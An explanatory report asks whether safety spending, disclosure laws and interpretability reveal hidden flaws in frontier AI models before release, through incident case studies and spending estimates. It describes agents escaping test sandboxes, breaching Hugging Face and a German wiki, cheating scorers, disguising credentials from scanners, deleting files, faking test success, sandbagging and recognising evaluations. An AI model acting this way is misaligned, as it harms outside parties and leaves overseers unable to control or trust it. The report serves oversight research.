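# Do safety spending, disclosure laws and interpretability reveal hidden flaws in frontier AI models before release?

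## What is a hidden flaw, and what does it mean to find one in time?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer questions in most academic subjects and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A handful of companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers have tended to define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

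Developers train a frontier model on data without specifying all its behaviour in advance, then test it to learn what the training produced. Some of what it produced may not show in ordinary use. There are three main ways to find it: companies pay for safety work, laws require companies to disclose their tests and incidents, and researchers practise interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent and do. Whether these methods work in time depends partly on the facts and partly on what counts as a flaw, as finding one, and as release.

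### From training to public release

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, then adjusts it until it acts like the intended kind of assistant. This second stage is usually called post-training. The developer tests the model after training, but also saves snapshots during training and tests those, sometimes together with a "helpful-only" variant. This variant lacks safeguards, so it gives a better idea of what the model could do for someone who got round them.

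Then employees start using the model for their own work, which is called internal deployment. This usually happens well before public release, when people outside the company can use the model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at weeks or months (for OpenAI's GPT-4 it was about six months). Internal models may run with fewer safeguards than the public version, and they often have access that customers' copies don't, such as to the company's own code and training systems.

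Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes one such path in unusual detail. A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Early training results pointed to a large jump in ability, so for the first time Anthropic kept a new model out of its staff's automated coding tools for 24 hours while a team ran roughly a dozen checks. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use on February 24. Six weeks later, on April 7, it announced access for a limited set of partners doing defensive security work, and decided against general release.

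### Kinds of hidden flaw

A hidden flaw is a harmful tendency, capability or training fault that a model's ordinary behaviour does not show and that its developer does not yet know of. This definition excludes a weakness that the developer has measured and accepted, even if it is dangerous, and a defect that every user can see, such as getting sums wrong.

One kind of hidden flaw is an unintended goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside service and used it to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The testers wanted the model to solve the task, but its behaviour served to get a passing grade instead. It is debatable whether "goal" is the right word for this. Anthropic investigated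 comparable episodes in Mythos Preview and concluded that the model was recklessly trying to finish the user's task and had no separate aim. The distinction matters more for how to fix the flaw than for how much damage it does, because a model taking a reckless shortcut can delete the same files as one following a hostile plan.

A model may also have a capability that tests fail to reveal. A much-discussed example is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's findings by the law firm CMS, reports that at the end of 2025 models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but AISI had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. Tests can also understate a capability because of their own limits. When outside testers ran Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks,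 its performance was still rising when it reached the limit on the amount of text it could process, so their scores were a lower bound on its ability.

Behaviour that changes under test is harder to deal with, because it makes the test less reliable. A model might behave well when a situation looks like an evaluation and differently in real use. To do this, it needs evaluation awareness, which means recognising, whether or not it says so, that it is probably being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example. In a staged scenario, a Claude model could have blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut it down. It did not, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But a tool that translates the model's activations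 (the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text) into English produced the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." This does not prove that the model would have blackmailed a real engineer, but it makes the good result weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

The last kind is a fault in the training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same translation tool on these conversations and found the model fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. That led them to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language.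 Anyone could see the symptom but not its cause. The kinds often overlap, because a data fault can also produce an unintended goal.

### Finding, reporting, disclosing, fixing

Catching a flaw takes at least four steps. First, someone finds it, which means recognising it as a flaw and not merely having the evidence stored. Second, that person reports it to people in the company who have the power to act. Third, the company discloses it to a regulator, those affected or the public. Fourth, someone fixes it by changing the model or its safeguards so that the flaw no longer causes harm.

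The order can vary. A company can fix a flaw and tell nobody, and an outsider can find one before the developer does. Disclosure can also be partial. California exempts the reports that companies must file on the gravest incidents from its public records law, so a company can meet its reporting duty without the public learning anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) ask separately how OpenAI detected the breach, how quickly it alerted the affected parties and how it stopped the harm, and a good answer to one of these questions would not answer the others.

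A hypothetical company is a month from releasing a coding agent. Nobody has noticed that in very long sessions, when a software test keeps failing, the agent sometimes deletes the test and reports success.

If the company doubles its testing budget, its testers are more likely to see a long session go wrong. But they may still file the transcript under routine bugs, and the people who decide on the release may never hear of it. If a law makes the company publish a summary of its risk assessments, even an honest and complete summary will leave out the deleted tests when no one at the company knows about them. Suppose an engineer does find the behaviour with an interpretability tool, her managers listen, and the system card describes it. The company might then retrain the agent until the behaviour disappears from every session its testers can stage, but customers will still get the flaw if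 it persists in sessions ten times as long.

### Where each means is supposed to act

Spending buys computing power and people's time, so it acts mainly on the first and last steps. Anthropic reports that its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview took many hundreds of hours of expert work. Experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts by hand, and Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands for targeted tests. Much of this work belongs to an alignment audit, a systematic search of a model for unintended goals or behaviour. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* places audits before deployment and treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards as separate work.

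Disclosure law acts on the third step. Staff of a California Assembly committee described SB 53 as a light-touch bill that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill also protects whistleblowers. That protection affects the second step, since an employee who fears for her job may keep quiet. Supporters can also hope that disclosure law improves the first step, because a company that has to publish its assessments has a reason to do them properly. But Arnold and Llerena point out that a company gains by assessing risk less rigorously, or not at all, if it has to report only when it carries out an assessment and no rule sets a minimum for that assessment.

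Interpretability is meant to help people find flaws and diagnose their causes. Diagnosis makes a repair more likely to hold. Interpretability provides white-box methods, which are tests that read or change a model's internal state. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. For instance, a tester might ask the model thousands of varied questions, or write the first words of its answer and let it continue. An outsider with an ordinary account can do a lot of black-box testing, but white-box testing needs access to the model's internals, which for most frontier models only the developer can grant. In the case of the Russian replies, a black-box test was enough to show that something was wrong, and the white-box tool suggested why.

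### Before which release?

The deadline implied by "before release" depends on what counts as release. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. The law requires a public report on a new model by the time it is deployed. Large developers must separately send a state office confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. Others use the word more loosely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release.

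The difference matters because models can do harm before customers have them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay from the testing organisation METR, argues that pre-deployment testing "does nothing to catch AI systems misbehaving during training" or during internal use. By the autumn of 2026, there had been incidents besides the Hugging Face breach. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from AISI, describes how agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's own hacking tests. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls before it resumed most of its testing.

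Whether Mythos Preview's flaws were found in time depends heavily on which date one uses as the deadline. The 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviours, which Anthropic later saw while monitoring internal use. There were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs for every user. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page. Anthropic wrote that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed those versions internally. It explained that its automated auditor has trouble imitating very long working sessions, that rare behaviours appear only in a large number of transcripts, and that a one-day review draws attention to the most blatant failures.

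Anthropic found these flaws in time if the deadline was April 7, and it retrained the model before its partners received the final version, but it was late if the deadline was February 24. Even February may be too late a deadline, because in about 0.01% of training episodes the model had already bypassed network restrictions and downloaded data that let it cheat on its task. Anthropic reports that internal monitoring also caught rare cases of a later model, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers. Internal deployment is therefore one of the better ways to find flaws, but it puts the company's own systems, and sometimes other people's, at risk in the meantime.

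### Two kinds of evidence

Researchers can test how well a method finds flaws by planting flaws in a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, into copies of an openly available model. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to admit to it, which made 56 models. Because the researchers know which behaviour they planted in each model, they can score an auditor's guesses as right or wrong and compare methods.

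A planted flaw may not resemble a natural one. Many of these models readily revealed their planted behaviour when asked, which is why the second round of training was necessary. Models that learned a behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples. Nobody knows which method, if either, produces flaws closer to those that arise by accident in a frontier model. Anthropic has run a similar exercise on a model with one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd behaviours, including putting chocolate in every recipe. It calls this a toy model and says the results need cautious reading.

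Real cases avoid this problem because their flaws actually occurred. But we can't calculate what share of real flaws a method catches, because we don't know how many it missed. Thirty incidents in a monitoring log could be thirty out of thirty-one or thirty out of three thousand. To narrow this range for a monitor that flags cheating, AISI ran it on examples that staff had already identified by hand, but AISI still calls its counts lower bounds. Such a check can show whether the monitor misses cheating that people spotted, but it can't reveal cheating that both missed. Anthropic wrote of the problems it had discovered in its models and its own testing, "We are not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines." The public record is even less complete, because it contains only the cases that someone chose, or was obliged, to publish.

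## How did the hidden flaws known so far come to light?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, praising poor ideas and telling people what they wanted to hear. Users began posting examples almost at once, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28. OpenAI wrote that May that its routine tests and small trials with users had looked good, and that none of its release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

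Anyone who used ChatGPT could run into that flaw. Most of the cases from 2026 began in tests, training runs and staff tools, which customers don't see. These cases came to light only when someone inside the company noticed or when a model caused trouble for someone outside it.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent (a copy of a model assigned to one task) was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many of them found ways to message each other, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

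The first signs came two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 12, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal software package server asking for the file. Other agents found the note and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the same server to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the server as a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

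OpenAI describes a second missed chance in its longer technical report. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board. But the leaders of the response did not know about the board or see why it mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 the agents had a new board.

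OpenAI therefore had good evidence of the problem at least twice before the attack on Hugging Face. The June responders described the message board correctly, but the finding did not get to people who would stop the tests. OpenAI has since written that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Its training records contained more evidence. When OpenAI reviewed them after the breach, it found that complex cheating and forbidden communication between agents had both risen during a training run that contributed to the main model.

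The agents began compromising parts of Hugging Face on July 11. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real security signals from noise, detected the intrusion, and the company had cut the agents off by July 13. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system but did not know which model the system used. Its staff had first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an openly available model that they could run themselves.

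On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that the intruder was its own agents. On July 19, another alert at OpenAI, about unusual credential activity, started an investigation. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. When they told Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on July 21.

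OpenAI took about eight weeks from the first sighting to recognise what its agents were doing, and Hugging Face took about two days to find the intrusion. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a break-in is easier to recognise than an odd note on a server.

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the agents sooner. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and OpenAI ran them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had used hindsight to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour, so the version it had in early July might have done worse. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, since the June 27 alert led to a competent investigation that stopped nothing.

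### What the outside investigators could examine

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published their findings on August 26 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

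The investigators also changed the account of the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI had written that the models were after the test's answers. METR found that agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answers without Hugging Face, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Most of the attack seems to have been an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

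Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This may help explain why earlier testing had not exposed the full problem, since a model is less likely to look for other people's servers when it can do the task honestly.

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation. The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. This left out the first signs in May and the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems, which continued until July 19. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The outside report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but the account of who at OpenAI noticed what, and when,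 comes mostly from OpenAI.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and ended up with about 1,300. Many were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents, and they sometimes took a while to catch the agents' mistakes.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, raised a different worry in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). He said groups like METR depend on the companies for access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. METR acknowledged that it had been aware its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

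The question of whether anyone found this flaw before release only partly applies, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Customers get a more restrained version. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that these could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

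### The wiki incident

Nine days after those reports, the public learned of another swarm of OpenAI agents, this time because outsiders had gone looking. In late August, a group that included Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, searched the web for signs of unauthorised agents and found them on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. Reuters broke the story on September 4 in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

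SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents, under more than 3,700 names, on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were working on timed research questions and used the pages to share answers and ways around their restrictions. About half the accounts had names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

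The researchers could date most of this because wikis keep their edit history. Willison, a software developer who republished their data in searchable form, lists test edits elsewhere on May 11 and the first posts on DseWiki on May 24. In June a moderator noticed the traffic and started deleting pages, and the agents made backups in response. On June 21, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would. The editing stopped the next day. The researchers concluded that OpenAI staff had probably found the agents and shut them down.

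That inference is strong but circumstantial, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Others said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. If the June 21 visitors were staff who understood what they saw, OpenAI found the flaw within about four weeks, and the public learned of it eleven weeks after that.

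OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on September 5. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) quotes the company's view that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI also said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as a research matter to write up in papers and system cards. It handled the wiki posts this way, but the Hugging Face breach went through its security process and so became public within a day of OpenAI making the connection. The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

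On September 16, OpenAI published a voluntary disclosure process, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and six reports of model behaviour from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, describes the incidents as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data.

### What testers, monitors and customers noticed

Two of OpenAI's outside testing partners had meanwhile caught models leaving the bounds of their tests. OpenAI (2026) published both cases on August 4. AISI started a hacking test on July 25 in which its agents acted against real people. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on August 3. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved a model from another, unnamed developer. AISI had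 given the agents internet access without telling them exactly how they could use it, which it considers a possible contributing cause.

The second partner, the security company Irregular, told OpenAI on July 29 that a model had broken into a real website. Irregular had meant to keep the test offline but had misconfigured it, and the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain. The model had been told it had no internet access and apparently took the site for its assigned target, so this incident is weaker evidence of a flaw in the model than the Hugging Face case.

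Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases after July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that their systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems. Irregular had notified other developers about related incidents in its test environment, so some of these cases may overlap with Irregular's. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. At least some of the evidence could therefore have been found before July.

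One case at OpenAI went much better. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what happened. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying. When told to post some results only to an internal chat, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and also posted them on a public site, because the public benchmark's instructions asked for that. On another task, it disguised a credential so a security scanner would not recognise it.

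OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. That is encouraging, but replaying known failures is a weaker test of whether the safeguards would catch new ones. OpenAI gave no dates for the failures or the pause, so readers cannot tell how long the discovery took.

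Another flaw lay in the training process. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch bad intentions, so they try not to reward or penalise what it contains. Otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. In May 2026, after releasing several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded their reasoning during training. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, a forum summary of its post, adds that OpenAI saw no clear sign of the models becoming harder to monitor. But a model that had learned to hide its reasoning well might not show a clear sign either.

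Customers found at least one flaw by losing data. Several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. According to the same entry, OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. If the warning covered this behaviour, OpenAI already knew about the flaw and had accepted it, and customers discovered only how much damage it could do.

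| Flaw | First finder | Route | Before or after public release | Which means played a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | Users, though some testers had doubts | Public complaints | After | Spending: paid testers raised doubts, but OpenAI released the update |
| OpenAI grades models' reasoning by accident | OpenAI | Internal check of training | After | Spending |
| Long-horizon model gets round restrictions | OpenAI | Monitored internal use | Before | Spending |
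| Agents cheat together and breach Hugging Face | OpenAI saw early signs; Hugging Face found the breach | Staff observation and security monitoring | Main model never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol already out | Spending, at both companies |
| Agents leave the bounds of outside tests | AISI and Irregular | Security monitoring at AISI; Irregular's route not public | After, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Spending, by the testers |
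| Agents take over a German wiki | A moderator saw the traffic; outside researchers exposed it | Web search and edit history | Models not identified | Disclosure law: a report to the EU, date unknown |
| Anthropic's and Meta's systems enter outside organisations' systems | Not public | Disclosed after the Hugging Face breach | Not public | Not public |
| GPT-5.6 deletes users' files | Developers using it | Reports of lost data | After | None known, unless testing led to OpenAI's warning |

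The long-horizon model is the only clear case of a flaw found before release, and it was found through use after the planned tests had missed it. The same was true of Claude Mythos Preview's 24-hour review. None of the flaws in the table is known to have been found through interpretability. The monitors in these cases read what models write and do, not their activations, although reading activations did help explain Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian.

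### Why these cases are a biased sample

A flaw gets into the table only if it leaves a trace, someone recognises the trace and someone publishes it.

Several of these models revealed their flaws through their own actions. The long-horizon model escaped its restrictions and then posted its work in public, where other people built on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI safety, points out in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that models seem to be escaping largely to report that they have finished a task. This pattern is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that escaped for another reason and didn't reveal it would be missing from the known cases.

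Cases with a victim outside the company are also more likely to become public. Hugging Face had its own security staff and reasons to publish. California officials held that the breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so if the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, the public might not have learned of the breach.

Differences in what companies publish also distort the record. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of them, including 13 from the card for Mythos Preview, and an OpenAI blog post supplied the other three. The simplest explanation for Anthropic's sevenfold higher count is that it had published more individual cases in enough detail for METR to use. The table above over-represents OpenAI instead, partly because the Hugging Face breach led reporters and volunteers to look harder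 at that company.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

If two teams search the same model independently, researchers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists count fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If few are, the lake must hold many more fish than either catch.

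Suppose the first audit finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws appear on both lists. The second audit has found a fraction m/n₁ of the flaws on the first list. If it is just as good at finding the rest, it has found the same fraction of all the flaws in the model. That fraction is also n₂ divided by the unknown total, so m/n₁ = n₂/total, which rearranges to:

total = n₁ × n₂ / m

In an invented example, one audit finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 5 in common. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. Together the audits have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so about 30 are still unknown.

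The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the teams had by chance found 3 flaws in common, it would have been 100, and with 7 it would have been about 43. The teams also have to agree on when two findings are the same flaw, which is harder than telling whether a fish has been caught before.

The more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the model really has 60 flaws, of which 12 are so obvious that any competent audit finds them. Both teams find those 12, and the first team also finds 8 of the 48 hard ones while the second finds 3 different ones. Their lists still have 20 and 15 entries, but now share 12, so the formula gives 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Having found 23 different flaws, the teams would conclude that about 2 remain, when the real number is 37. Teams that use similar methods will tend to make this mistake, because they find the same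 easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. If the teams instead look in different places, say one at coding and the other at medical advice, the estimate will tend to be too high, because their lists will have little in common however thorough they are.

METR used the same reasoning to check its records of the Hugging Face incident. It picked 100 messages from the main board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board. But OpenAI had gathered most of the transcripts by searching for agents that used that board, so the check could not reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. METR had to look for those separately and believes they account for a small minority of the messages.

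The search for more wikis shows how hard it is to get independent counts in practice. Volunteers started finding new sites within hours of the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, published by Reuters, then compared the findings of six investigators or groups. One researcher counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group counted 23. If those lists were independent and had 9 sites in common, the capture-recapture formula would give an estimate of 46 sites in total. But Von Arx's group had counted credible finds, possibly including other people's, and many of the investigators had searched for text or usernames that also appeared on the German wiki. A site where agents used different names and worked on different questions could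 escape all of these searches, and Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there."

The formula can even give an estimate that leaves nothing to find. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that a monitor reviewing the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents caught every incident that employees had reported, plus others that they had not. Because the monitor's list contains all of the employees' reports, m equals n₁ and the estimated total is n₂, the number the monitor found. More likely, employees report the blatant cases, which the monitor also catches, and both miss agents whose sessions look normal.

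## How much do AI companies spend on looking for flaws?

Most of the flaws described so far were found through work that a company or public body paid for, such as security monitoring or having staff watch a new model in use. The cost of that work is largely unknown. The closest public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development (R&D) computing power during one week of July 2026. That share includes a lot of work other than looking for flaws, and may exclude some work that does look for them.

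### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies, estimates that safety work used 6% of AI research compute. The estimate covers July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems carried out themselves took about 12% in the same week. The two shares may overlap, since an AI agent can do safety research too.

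Converting the percentage into dollars requires Anthropic's total spending, which the company published in October in its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, mostly on R&D, as Downing (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Less than a third went to serving customers. The headline figures reported from the filing include no total for safety.

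If R&D accounted for two-thirds of the computing bill, or about $6 billion, and safety accounted for 6% of that throughout, safety computing cost about $360 million over six months. If R&D accounted for only half the bill, the figure is about $270 million. Both estimates apply the safety share from one week in July to the preceding January to June, and assume that R&D covers the same spending in the prospectus and the September estimate. They could easily be off by a factor of two.

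Salaries come on top, and here the public figures are thinner still. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives revenue of $6.6 million per employee, which implies a staff of somewhat over 5,000, but not how many of them work on safety. The direct human effort in one audit can be cheap by comparison. Even at an invented rate of $1,000 an hour, 900 hours of expert work on a model like Mythos Preview would cost less than $1 million. (This leaves out the people who built the tools, and the computing.)

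Anthropic could afford to spend much more on looking for flaws. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026). Chips and experts' attention are therefore more likely than money to limit its search. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would give up for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal business. If so, readers can infer little about the size of Anthropic's safety spending from the lack of a total in the headlines.

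OpenAI has disclosed less. Parekh puts its share offering in 2027, so there is no public prospectus yet. The best outside estimate of its research spending comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, and most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. The total presumably includes some safety testing, but the estimate does not list it separately.

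Outsiders can estimate the cost of a final training run because they can often work out how many arithmetic operations it took. Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would cost about $250 million. The chip in Denain and Wu's calculation can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 25% of that peak, the run needs about 112 million chip-hours, at $2.25 each. Both the 25% and the $2.25 are near the middle of the ranges that Denain and Wu use, and the estimate changes a lot if they change. Outsiders can't even start such a calculation for safety tests. They can learn about a published model's training from clues such as its size and the amount of text it learned from, but a test that ran inside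 the company and found nothing usually leaves no such clues.

### What counts as safety spending

"Safety" spending can cover alignment research, filters that block dangerous requests, protection of the model against theft, red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), interpretability, and the lawyers who handle SB 53. All of these may deserve heavy spending, but spending more on theft protection and lawyers is unlikely to reveal that a coding agent deletes failing tests.

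Anthropic's search for flaws in its models is hard to separate from its other work. According to the company's *Alignment* page, its alignment team trains Claude to be honest and harmless, works out what character the assistant should have, and tests whether the training worked. Only the testing looks for flaws, and the researchers who do it may also do the other work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes another group, which measures what models can do and builds prototype defences. Its recent work includes a service that looks for vulnerabilities in open-source software. Such work can reveal a previously unknown capability in the model, but most of the flaws it finds are in other people's programs.

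Red-teaming sometimes looks for unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with outsiders who had tried to beat its biological weapons filters for reward money between April and September 2026, and in October it declared its goal of matching them complete. This search looked for unknown weaknesses, but only in a filter for one danger that Anthropic had already identified. It would not have found an unintended goal in the model itself.

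A narrow definition, by contrast, can leave out work that finds flaws. An accountant could reasonably classify as ordinary research much of the staff use that exposed flaws in OpenAI's long-horizon model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for tracking what companies use their chips for, lists monitoring separately from R&D. If Anthropic does the same, its 6% excludes the monitoring that caught Mythos Preview's worst behaviour.

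Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety computing over the half-year, but no public information shows how much of that went into looking for flaws. The search would have cost $90 million if it used a quarter of the safety computing, and $270 million if it used three-quarters.

### Counting publications and people

Without budgets to examine, outsiders have counted publications. In January 2026, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from Google DeepMind's index of papers for *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which surprised Finke because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety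 of the three.

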